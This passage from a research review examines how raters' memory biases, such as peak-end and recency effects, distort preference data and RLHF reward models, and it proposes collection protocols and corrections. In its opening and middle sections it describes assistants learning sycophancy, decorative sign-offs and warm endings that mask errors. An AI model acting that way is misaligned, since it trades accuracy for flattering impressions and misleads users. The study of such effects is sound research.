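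An assistant trained on such a reward would probably put more effort into endings and into one memorable moment per conversation, and less into routine accuracy. It might favor endings that take little work, because a cheerful summary is easier to produce than a working program. Xie and Li's results with redesigned final pages suggest that decoration near the end can raise a rating by about a point. Since an assistant can't know which turn will be the last, it might learn to make every turn sound like a conclusion. After training on users' heart reactions, Meta's chatbot said goodbye turn after turn, which shows that such a habit can develop, though not that memory causes it.

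The effect of the bias also depends heavily on how developers assign a rating of a whole conversation to its individual answers. If they credit the last message, they reward sign-offs, as happens with users' hearts. If they spread the rating evenly, B's four mediocre turns get as much credit as its excellent fifth. Either way, errors in a conversation that ends well are not penalized individually.

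### When the bias has nothing to attach to

If a distorted memory raises the scores of two answers equally, as it does when both answers follow the same conversation, the reward model learns nothing from the distortion. Most preference data compare answers to the same conversation, so they are largely protected from this bias.

Randomizing the order also makes any recency effect independent of the text, so even a strong effect does not reverse the ranking. If averaging raters read A and B one after the other, and fresher memory adds 1.5 points to the second, they would choose A 91% of the time when it comes second and 34% when it comes first, or 63% overall. The fitted gap between A and B shrinks from 0.83 to 0.51, but A still ranks higher.

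Harmful biases lie between these cases and uniform noise, because they affect some pairs much more than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this for raters who compare recorded behaviours by giving each pair its own probability N that the rater reverses the correct choice. The rater might do so because the two behaviours look alike or an important detail is hard to notice. While N is below one half, raters still choose the better option most of the time. A memory bias strong enough to reverse A and B would push N above one half for pairs with contrasting endings and leave it near zero for the rest. If N were 0.8 for a tenth of all pairs and zero for the rest, the average error rate would be only 8%, which a developer might mistake for ordinary carelessness.

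### How training amplifies a rater bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens a bias that the reward model has learned. Their subject is agreement with a user's false belief, the behaviour that became notorious with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but most of the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. They assume an ideal form of training that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting point. If c is the strength of the penalty, then for any two answers:

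new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / c)

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the assistant already gives, those with the behaviour have a higher average value of exp(r / c) than those without it, where r is the score. Under light training, this condition simplifies to having a higher average score.

A small bias in raters can change the assistant's behavior substantially. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift in raters' choices from 50% to 53% widens the score gap by about 0.12. Suppose warm endings outscore plain ones by only this amount, and c is 0.1 (an invented value). Training then multiplies the odds of a warm ending by 3.3. An assistant that ended half of its conversations warmly before training would end 77% of them warmly afterward.

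The effect also depends on how much the assistant's behaviour varied to begin with. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour barely drifts when the starting model shows it nearly always or nearly never. In the same example, warm endings that started at 1% would rise only to about 3%. But stronger training weakens this protection. With c at 0.02, warm endings would rise from 1% to 80%.

The score gap can come only from what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which only one answer has the behaviour. If both conversations in a pair end warmly, the comparison gives the reward model no information about the value of warm endings. Even a behaviour that wins most of the mixed pairs can become rarer, because the average depends on log-odds, which grow steeply as a choice becomes one-sided. A few comparisons with an obvious right answer can therefore outweigh a weak bias in many near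 ties. If a warm ending wins 55% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth, where it covers up a serious mistake, the average log-odds are −0.11, and light training would make warm endings slightly rarer.

Extreme scores influence the assistant more when training is heavy. A few answers with very high scores can make a behaviour more common, even if its average score is lower than that of the alternatives. This could matter for vivid moments, which may be rare but score very highly when they succeed, though nobody has tested this.

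Shapira and colleagues tested whether such gaps exist in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

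The experiment is good evidence that the direction of a reward gap predicts which way behaviour changes. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers did not trace the gaps to the human choices behind the reward models. Moreover, the reward models gave the correction the higher score on most questions.

Researchers could run the same test on endings by writing warm and plain closing messages for the same conversations and comparing the scores. Higher scores for the warm ones would not show that memory caused the difference.

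### What studies of real raters add

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to showing that rater error changes actual labels. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100, they found that 18.6% of majority verdicts flip without the most inconsistent raters. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled it harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels from only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels from only the less consistent half changed it for 11.

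In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, the 13.2-point shift in ratings is the difference between the averages of the more and less consistent halves of raters, although they present it as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would therefore move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Inconsistent raters were still clearly more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating.

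A shared bias of this kind could pass into a reward model, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. They also did not vary what raters could see or how long they waited before judging. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks more like having no opinion than misremembering.

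Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit but have no results yet. They suspect that raters under strain reward answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. The audit would give models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. It would measure, among other things, how early validation appears and how much of it there is compared with redirection. If strained raters influenced training, the pattern should be strong on the distressing prompts and weak on the neutral ones.

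The pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It can show whether the measurements work but not whether rater stress caused any difference. Only one of the five predictions is directly about raters, namely that their preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that companies keep private. The plan does not concern memory, but research on raters' memory biases faces the same difficulty, because many causes can produce the same habit in an assistant and only data about the raters can separate them.

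Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a bias need not come from human raters each time. A model that has absorbed the bias can pass it on when it judges answers used to train another model. A preference for strong endings could spread this way, even through AI judges that have the full transcript.

### A simulated rater who favours the end

Simulation makes it possible to isolate a bias, because the researcher knows the true rewards. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a set of simulated raters for testing methods that train agents from comparisons of short clips. One of them is "myopic", which they explain by the possibility that a person remembers and focuses more on the end of a clip. This rater prefers the clip with the higher value of:

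weighted reward = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + γ r_(H−1) + r_H

Here H is the number of steps, r₁ to r_H are the true rewards, and γ is 0.9. The last step counts fully, and each earlier step counts 90% as much as the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last seven carry more than half the total weight, and the first counts for less than a hundredth as much as the last.

The same γ has little effect over a short conversation. Applied to the six turns of A and B, it gives A 12.1 and B 9.4, so the rater still prefers A. The preference flips only when γ falls below about 0.72. The myopic rater also shows a recency effect but gives no extra weight to peaks. Lee and colleagues never compare clips of different lengths, so their benchmark can't test duration neglect.

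Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, giving the rater one flaw at a time. The agents often did badly when the rater reversed 10% of choices at random or chose probabilistically. Lee and colleagues single out these two raters as harmful and don't include the myopic one, which suggests its effect was milder. However, they report the myopic rater's results only in charts and don't discuss them separately.

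Myopia might do little damage in these tasks for two reasons. An agent that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well throughout, so giving the ending extra weight rarely changes which clip has the higher total. The reward model also scores each step by what the agent is doing, not by its position in the clip. The same stride can fall at the start of one clip and the end of another, so the extra weight on endings gives no type of stride a lasting advantage. Conversations offer less protection, because a reward model can learn to favour thanks, summaries and final results, which nearly always come near the end.

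Later researchers have included the myopic rater among several kinds of simulated error to make noise more realistic. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from unreliable preferences, includes it among its simulated raters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted it to simulated users who label single clips as good or bad. For each label, they randomly picked one of five flaws, including myopia. They set γ to 0.90 at the lower noise level, where the five flaws together altered 16% of the labels, and to 0.85 at the higher level, where they altered 28%. Their method, which pools feedback from users with similar tastes, largely kept its lead over the alternatives. But myopia applied to only about a fifth of the labels, and they did not test it alone.

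In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) applied all five flaws to every comparison, again with γ at 0.9. They measured how well the trained agents satisfied each simulated user on a scale from 0 to 1. The conventional method trains a separate agent on each user's reward model. With 12 users, its average satisfaction across four settings was 0.25 whether the raters were perfect or flawed. With 100 users, it was 0.26 with perfect raters and 0.23 with flawed ones.

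These small differences do not show that such flaws are harmless, because the training method limited how much of the bias could remain. Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with a perfect rater on at least 90% of new comparisons. Developers who rely on human raters cannot make this check because they have no perfect rater.

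## Collecting judgments that depend less on memory

Developers can change when raters judge, what they can see and which question they answer, even without a perfect rater to check them against. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from experiments with unpleasant noises, older voice assistants and a driving game. None of it measures how much memory bias these changes would remove from the data used to train current assistants.

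### Rating each turn as it happens

Asking for a momentary rating after every answer counters peak, recency and fading effects, because the rater has almost nothing to recall. The app shows a short scale under each answer and stores the rating before the next answer appears.

Some current data collection comes close to having people rate each turn as it happens. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, participants rated every turn, but only after the conversation had ended. Each point on the 1–5 scale had a description. A 3 meant that the answer gave some inspiration but too little detail, and a 5 meant that no better response was obvious. Participants gave 84% of turns a 4 or 5. For the rest, they picked a main reason for the low rating, such as an unmet requirement or advice they could not use in practice. They also answered questions about the conversation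 as a whole.

The descriptions give raters a standard that doesn't depend on remembering earlier answers. The conversations averaged 4.4 answers, so using the same scale after each answer would have meant four or five interruptions per conversation. A long coding session could have dozens. Google's developers seldom voted even when voting took one click, and people who have to grade every answer may ask fewer questions, which would change the conversations.

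Asking users about only a few randomly chosen turns interrupts them less, as does having other people rate the turns later. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a small test with eight users of Amazon's Alexa, in which outside annotators' ratings of single responses correlated at 0.76 with the users' own. But outsiders can usually tell whether Alexa has done what someone asked, while judging a gift idea requires knowing the person. On the benchmark's planning tasks, the ratings of the best AI judge without information about the user correlated at only 0.21 with users' own ratings, compared with 0.36 for a judge given a summary of the user's profile and past ratings.

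Rating each turn may also change the final rating. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, explain why with the example of a play whose moments a viewer rates 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. Suppose the viewer's overall score is halfway between the average and the last moment. The play then gets 7.75, and the same moments in reverse order get 5.25. If the viewer instead scores each of three acts this way and averages only those scores, the results are 6.75 and 6.25. If every moment counts as a separate part, both versions get 6.5. On this account, someone who had scored each turn of conversations A and B would prefer A, which has the higher average.

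Their experiment supports the idea. Fifty-four students listened to annoying sounds that grew louder or quieter in different patterns, with the same total intensity, and rated how annoying each sequence was from 0 to 100. Unbroken sequences scored 81.5 when they ended by getting louder and 51.3 when they ended by getting quieter. With short silences between the parts, the scores were 74.3 and 58.8, so the gap fell by about half. Some students also rated their annoyance continuously while listening, which also weakened the effect of the pattern. Ariely and Zauberman speculate that continuous rating leads people to divide the experience into parts themselves.

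In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) tested the effect of continuous rating on 40 people as a vise pressed on a finger. Each person did one set of 21 trials with continuous ratings and one without, in an order that varied between people. Here too, the pattern mattered less when people rated as they went along. But in the cold-water experiments, students preferred the long trial about as often with momentary ratings as without them.

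This side effect helps developers who want final ratings to depend less on the ending, but it also means that final ratings from people who rated every turn aren't comparable with ratings from people who didn't. Researchers who use turn ratings to measure memory bias may also underestimate the bias in ordinary users, who don't rate every turn.

Some qualities don't belong to any single turn. An assistant might suggest a good itinerary for each day of a holiday but send the traveller to the same museum twice. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), annotators judged conversations with older systems. How well the system understood the user across the whole conversation accounted for 63% of the variation in overall impressions, and the relevance of its turns for 57%. The gap is small, and the same annotators gave all the ratings, so a good general impression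 could have raised all of them. Still, the result fits the assumption, which Smith and colleagues attribute to whole-conversation methods, that a conversation is more than the sum of its parts.

Raters can judge both single turns and whole conversations, so there is no need to choose between the two. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) describes a sensible way to divide the work for voice assistants. Annotators rated single turns, which they could do without following the whole conversation, and the users themselves rated the conversation as a whole.

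### Reviewing the conversation before judging it

If a rating has to come at the end, the app can show the transcript first. This is meant to counter forgetting and recency, but reading ten answers of 150 words takes about six minutes. Raters may also neglect information that is right in front of them, so they need a task that makes them use the transcript. Asking for the best and worst answers would be a poor task because it directs raters' attention to the peaks.

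Reconstructing a conversation part by part, as the Day Reconstruction Method does with a day, should spread users' attention more evenly across it. A user could divide the conversation into stages, such as explaining the problem, trying two repairs and testing the result, then rate each stage and finally the whole. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) showed in four experiments that dividing an experience into more parts reduces the influence of its overall trend and makes people weight the parts more equally. In Miron-Shatz's study of reconstructed days, the end of the day had no detectable influence on people's overall view of it, but a day differs from a conversation in too many ways to attribute this result to the method.

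Weighting stages equally can itself distort the comparison if the stages differ in length. Suppose a user splits conversation A into five good turns and a weak last one, with averages of 3 and 1. With equal weights, A scores 2. If the user splits B into four mediocre turns and two good ones, with averages of 1 and 3.5, B scores 2.25 and wins, which is the same reversal the peak-end rule produces. With three stages of two turns each, A wins by 2.67 to 1.83. Stages should therefore be of similar length, or the screen should show their length prominently.

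Where possible, the person who had the conversation should review it. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outside annotators agreed with users less about whole sessions than about single turns. Some users had given low ratings because the replies came too slowly, which a transcript doesn't show, or because the tone was too aggressive, which an outside annotator may not mind.

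### Asking a more precise question

Raters asked a vague question such as "How was it?" may answer with whatever comes to mind, often a salient moment or their current mood. A narrower question takes almost no extra effort to ask. In Scharbert and colleagues' happiness study, the last moment influenced people's answers less when they estimated their average response than when they said how happy they were in general.

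The Alexa test also had users rate the latest response in half of the 30 tasks and the interaction so far in the other half. Annotators' ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.76 for the latest response but only 0.36 for the interaction so far. Agreement among the annotators fell from 0.94 to 0.26. With only eight users, the exact figures mean little, but the drop is large. It shows that people judge the interaction so far in very different ways, not that the question is invalid.

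In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) tested wording and two stronger interventions, using the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier work. The researchers picked one of two rules, total reward or regret, and tried to get people to follow it, rather than asking which rule better describes people's choices. All participants first learned the game's rewards.

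In the first experiment, one group saw each drive's total reward, and another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use the numbers. Developers could not use this method directly, because they don't know the true rewards, but it tests how much extra information can change people's judgments.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained people to calculate either total reward or regret. Participants worked through an example and judged 12 practice pairs with feedback, and halfway through the researchers warned them against using the other rule. In the main task, the researchers asked trained participants which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", instead of which path they preferred. The third experiment changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others chose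 the path with "better immediate outcomes" (for total reward) or the one that "reflects better decision-making" (for regret).

Two follow-ups tested harder conditions. One trained people in the van game and then had them judge drives in a space game with different rewards. The other added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Regret excludes the effect of luck, but a third rule, change in expected return, includes it by adding the reward in the drive to the improvement in the van's prospects. The question for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

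The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule. Participants could also call two drives equal, so guessing would not score 50%. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase.

| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–42 | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3%* |
| Numbers on screen | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8%* |
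| Training | 10 | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5%* |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4%* |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3%* |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2%* |
| New question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
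| New question, with tunnels | 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both worked well within the same game. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for total reward. In the tunnel game, a second measure based on predicted probabilities showed that the question for change in expected return had unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret. Developers should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

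Regret training didn't carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to do the calculation than those who had learned the total-reward rule. Training is also more expensive, since people without it took about half as long and were paid $3.75 instead of $7.50.

Closer agreement usually led to better agents. Rewards learned from the influenced choices produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Training for total reward was the main exception. The researchers partly attribute its poor result to a lack of comparisons in which one drive reaches the destination early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the driving.

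Most of these groups were tiny. The significance tests treat each choice as separate evidence, although ten people made as many as 500 choices between them, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, for misunderstanding the game or preferring a drive that hit a sheep. The drives lasted at most three moves, which leaves little to forget, so the study shows that an interface can change the rule people apply but not that it can correct their memory.

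### Does this teach raters to give the expected answer?

People trained to report total reward will give judgments that match a formula based on total reward. The developer may then learn how well people follow instructions but nothing about what they want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are trying to change how people turn their values into a choice, not the values themselves. They also point out that no interface is neutral. Annotators already interpret the same instructions differently, and some change their answers when they know an AI will learn from them. Even with a perfect description of how people choose, a developer might still prefer choices that follow a simpler rule, because an algorithm can learn from them more easily.

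They also address a narrower concern, that the interventions merely taught people more about the game's rewards. Everyone in the analysis had passed a comprehension test. In the three main experiments, each group's choices fitted its own target rule better than the other groups' choices did. If one group had merely understood the rewards better, its choices should have fitted both rules best.

This reply is convincing for the game, where the researchers assigned the rewards and could check the result against them, but less so for conversations. How much a good ending makes up for a dull middle may be part of what a rater values, and no one can look up the right answer. Participants also followed rules that they only partly accepted. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those trained on total reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with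 6.3 for regret.

Asking raters to look at every turn before they answer helps them recover information they may have forgotten. Asking them to give every turn equal weight imposes a value judgment, because they could no longer give extra credit to the turn in which a program finally ran. A developer can test either instruction by comparing the resulting choices with those that untrained raters make when they have plenty of time and can see the whole conversation.

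### Random order, repeated items and random prompts

Randomising the order of answers, or of whole conversations, keeps recency and carryover from consistently favouring one assistant. Software can do this for free. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also train on every comparison twice, the second time with the positions and the label reversed, so that the reward model can't learn to favour one position. Neither method helps with the order of turns within a conversation, because the turns usually make sense in only one order.

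Repeated items show whether a rater has a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference on the spot and read identical questions differently. A developer might repeat one item in ten, swapping the order of the responses and waiting several days so that raters are less likely to remember their first verdict. This adds about 10% to the labelling cost. But a rater who always overvalues strong endings will still pass the test. To catch a shared memory bias, the developer would need to change the conditions between the two judgments, for example by having raters judge from memory the first time and with the transcript open the second.

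Random prompts address a different problem, which is that people volunteer feedback mostly when something stands out. In the customer-service chats studied in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), 84% of sessions had no survey answer. Of the customers who did answer, 45% were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied. Ratings of 4 or 5 stars made up 68% of the answers but came from only 11% of all sessions. The true share of satisfied customers could have been anywhere from 11% to 95%, depending on how the customers who didn't answer felt.

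An app can pick one answer in every few hundred at random and ask the user about it, instead of waiting for volunteers. Ordinary answers then have the same chance of selection as striking ones. Asking customers for online reviews similarly made the results less extreme. But people may not reply when asked. If half of them reply and 68% of those are satisfied, the satisfaction rate among everyone asked could still be anywhere from 34% to 84%. Sending fewer requests at least makes it practical to send reminders or pay for replies.

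### Asking again when the outcome is known

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, ratings of the same chatbot differed greatly before and after the outcome. Developers can collect both ratings and show users the transcript again before the later one, so that users know the outcome and don't have to rely on an old memory of the conversation. However, waiting for the second rating delays the data and some users drop out, and those whose results were unremarkable may be the least likely to return.

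Luck remains a problem, but asking two separate questions can help isolate its effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Total reward reflects that winning is better than losing, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A follow-up can similarly include one question about how things turned out and another about how good the advice was, given what the assistant could have known.

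### A protocol for one data set

Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of an assistant on conversations of about eight answers. Each of 1,000 paid participants plans two dinners that they intend to cook within a week, one with each version. Software randomises which version comes first and which dinner it helps with. The collection then runs as follows:

1. During the conversations, a random half of the participants rate three randomly chosen answers in each, as the answers appear. They use a five-point scale with a description for every point. The other half just talk to the assistant.
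2. After each conversation, a random half of each group rate it from memory. They then review the transcript in stages of two answers, rate each stage, and rate the whole again. The other participants go straight to the review and give only the later ratings.
3. Everyone says whether the plan holds together, for example whether it respects a guest's allergy throughout.
4. With both transcripts open, in random positions, participants choose the better conversation. A random tenth make the same choice again a few days later, before cooking, with the positions swapped.
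5. After the dinners, participants see the transcripts again. They report how each meal turned out, judge the advice given what the assistant could have known, and choose once more between the conversations.
6. Outside annotators, who don't know the users' ratings, rate every answer separately.

The developer stores the choices from steps 4 and 5 as separate labels and records what was on the screen, the order of events, the time of each judgment, and who did not return.

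The ratings from memory are collected to measure the bias. If memory exaggerates endings, annotators' ratings of the last answer should predict their overall ratings more strongly when they rate from memory than when they review the conversation first. With 1,000 conversations in each condition and standard deviations of about 1, the study could detect a difference between conditions of roughly 0.13 points in the overall rating per point on the last answer. Comparing people who did and didn't rate turns during the conversation shows whether rating turns changed their verdict. Comparing the ratings the two groups in step 2 gave after reviewing shows whether people stick to a verdict they have already given from memory.

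At $15 an hour, 2,000 conversations of 15 minutes cost $7,500. Turn ratings, reviews and follow-ups might add eight minutes per conversation, or $4,000. The outside annotators would add $4,000 more if they spend a minute on each of the 16,000 answers. The protocol more than doubles the cost. A developer with less money could run it on a tenth of the conversations and collect only the reviewed choice for the rest, but memory effects would have to be about three times as large to be detectable in the smaller sample.

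## Correcting for memory when fitting the reward model

Better questions and screens can't fix ratings and choices that a developer has already collected, so any correction to those data has to happen while fitting the reward model. A developer can write down how raters turn a conversation into a verdict and work backwards from the verdicts, let a neural network learn which moments raters weighted most, or give less weight to choices that look biased. Researchers have tried versions of these corrections on simulated raters, robots and multiple-choice questions, but not on verdicts that people gave from memory about conversations with an assistant.

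### Working backwards from the verdict

Suppose that a rater who judges a six-turn conversation from memory follows this formula:

overall rating = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₆q₆ + p × (highest q)

Here q₁ to q₆ are the qualities of the turns, w₁ to w₆ are the weights the rater gives them, and p is the extra weight of the best turn. If a rater blends the mean and the peak-end score equally, each of the first five turns has a weight of 0.083, the last turn has a weight of 0.333, and p is 0.25. Conversation A (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1) scores 2.33 and conversation B (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 3) scores 2.67, although A has the higher average quality.

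The correction has three steps:

1. For a subset of conversations, collect momentary ratings as well as a verdict from memory, and use a regression to estimate the weights and p.
2. Train a reward model to score single turns. For each of the other conversations, combine its turn scores using the estimated weights, compare the result with the rater's verdict, and adjust the turn scores to shrink the difference.
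3. Discard the weights and score each conversation by the plain average of its turn scores.

Suppose the reward model already scores the turns of A and B correctly. With the weights, it predicts verdicts of 2.33 and 2.67, which match the raters' verdicts, so the turn scores don't change. A model based on the wrong assumption that raters average the turns would predict 2.67 for A and 1.83 for B. Fitting it to the verdicts would lower A's turn scores by 0.33 on average and raise B's by 0.83, and the scores of B's four mediocre turns would probably rise too.

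The method also works for choices. The two weighted sums go into the Bradley-Terry formula, while A's underlying turn scores are still higher by 0.83 on average.

Replacing the weights with a plain average isn't always right. If raters still favour peaks and endings somewhat when they can see the whole transcript, that part of the weighting reflects their considered judgment. The developer can estimate a second set of weights from these full-view verdicts and use it in step 3. For example, if the peak-end score carries 20% of the weight in those verdicts, A leads by 2.53 to 2.17.

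The final verdicts of people who rate every turn seem to depend less on the pattern of the experience, so weights estimated from this subset may also understate memory bias in everyone else. Suppose the peak-end score carries 30% of the weight in the subset and 50% among other raters. Memory then shifts the gap between A and B by 1.17 points, and the correction removes only about 0.70 of that. A regains the lead, but by 0.37 points instead of 0.83.

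### What overall ratings leave open

Without momentary ratings, the developer can't estimate the weights, because each turn affects the overall rating only through the product of its weight and its quality. If the last turn adds 0.5 points to the rating, it could have a quality of 3 and the ordinary weight of one sixth, or a quality of 1.5 and a weight of one third. With more overall ratings, the developer could measure the 0.5 more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

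It can help if similar explanations come early in some conversations and late in others. If the reward model has to score them the same way wherever they appear, any extra credit for the late ones must come from the weights. But thanks and summaries seldom come early, so the data contain few such comparisons for them.

Choices between answers have the same ambiguity. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model. They add a bias term θ for each annotator, which applies only to answers with a declared attribute, such as greater length:

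perceived score = r + θ × (1 if the answer has the attribute, 0 if not)

They prove that the choices normally show how annotators' biases differ, but not the average bias. If every annotator gives warm endings an extra 0.5 points, the endings may really be worth 0.5 more, or the annotators may share a bias of 0.5. Both explanations predict the same choices.

By default, Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training. They tested it with 60 simulated annotators who tended to favour answers signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of favoured names from about half to 96–99%, and the method removed 81–95% of that rise. With 227 real annotators, who favoured longer answers, the method removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

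The simulated test had an obvious target, because the starting model used each group of names about equally often. But nobody knows how often an assistant should end warmly, and Ferrara and colleagues describe the choice of target as a normative decision. Disagreement among annotators also weakened the correction. When a third of them had the opposite bias on one attribute, the estimated shared bias was 0.62 to 0.68, although the annotators' actual biases averaged 1.13. Raters who differ in how much they favour endings could cause the same problem.

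Ferrara and colleagues suggest fixing the shared level with a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. For memory, raters with the transcript in view could provide these judgments. With evenly matched conversations, 400 choices from memory and 400 with the transcript in view would measure a shift in the score gap with a standard error of 0.14. This is enough to detect a shift of half a point, but detecting one of 0.12 would take more than 2,000 choices in each condition. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly adds labels on individual responses as anchors to solve a related problem, that choices alone can't determine the scale of both the scores and their uncertainty.

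Observing a person for longer doesn't necessarily reveal whether their memory is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose the user remembers every success correctly but recalls one failure in five as a success. An option that works half the time then seems to work 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 60% of the time would behave in exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased.

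Biechy and colleagues also prove that making an option fail several times in a row can expose confirmation bias, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would stop. The proof doesn't extend to fixed distortions like the one in the example. Changing how much the rater has to remember is a more direct intervention for memory.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. One of the simplest explanations is that a person has no preferences and just follows a fixed pattern of behaviour. Another, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses badly. A developer therefore needs an assumption about what raters want that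 comes from outside the behavioural data. Here, the assumption is that a verdict given with the whole exchange in view is closer to the rater's real preference than one given from memory.

### Learning the weights from choices

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let a neural network learn the weights instead of specifying them in advance. They trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. They doubt the usual assumption that raters add up the steps with equal weight, citing Kahneman's work on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments. They also doubt that the reward for each step depends only on the current situation and action. Their score for a clip of H steps is:

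clip score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r for a step can depend on everything up to that step, and its weight w can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes the clip in order and represents each step together with what came before. A final layer converts each representation into a reward and compares every step with every other to set the weights, which sum to one. Training adjusts the rewards and weights together until the clip scores fit people's choices.

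The table shows how well robots performed after training on different rewards. An expert scores 100 on the maze and locomotion tasks, while the figures for the robot arm are success rates. Each figure is an average over four data sets.

| Task | Current step only, equal weights | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
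| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The Preference Transformer outperformed the other learned rewards in all three groups, with the largest gain in the mazes. In the examples that Kim and colleagues plotted, its weights rose sharply at critical events, such as a turn towards the goal or a robot flipping over.

These results don't show that the weights captured a memory bias. The researchers labelled the clips themselves, 100 to 1,000 pairs per data set, and as experts they may judge differently from ordinary users. The method also did well when the labels came from a program that simply added up the true rewards. Kim and colleagues think the method's use of history helped in that case. The version with history and equal weights also used a different kind of network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

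A reward model that predicts biased choices well still has the bias, so an assistant trained to maximise its score would learn to produce conversations like B.

Kim and colleagues discard the weights before training the robot, using only the reward for each step. This removes a memory bias only if the network has stored it in the weights. The method doesn't ensure that, because the rewards can also depend on a step's position and may be higher for late steps. Discarding the weights can also lose useful information if raters had good reason to care most about a critical event.

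Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, consider whether to remove the bias at all. Their method learns from one score for a whole sequence of behaviour, which they note may be biased by the peak-end rule. In their example, a holiday planner learns from star ratings and shifts time and money towards the key moments of a trip. They leave open whether the planner should do this, but argue that the reward model needs to include the bias either way.

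More recent methods tackle neighbouring problems:

- *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide one rating of a conversation into scores for each turn. The data came from 1,656 video conversations between people, who rated afterwards how positive they had felt. The scores must add up to the original rating, so if memory has inflated the rating by a point, that point has to go to some turn. The instructions also tell the language model to look for salient utterances, which could reinforce a peak effect.
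- *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns what preferred clips have in common, averaging over the time steps in each clip. It aims to tolerate mislabelled pairs, but if most raters prefer strong endings from memory, the preferred clips will have strong endings in common.
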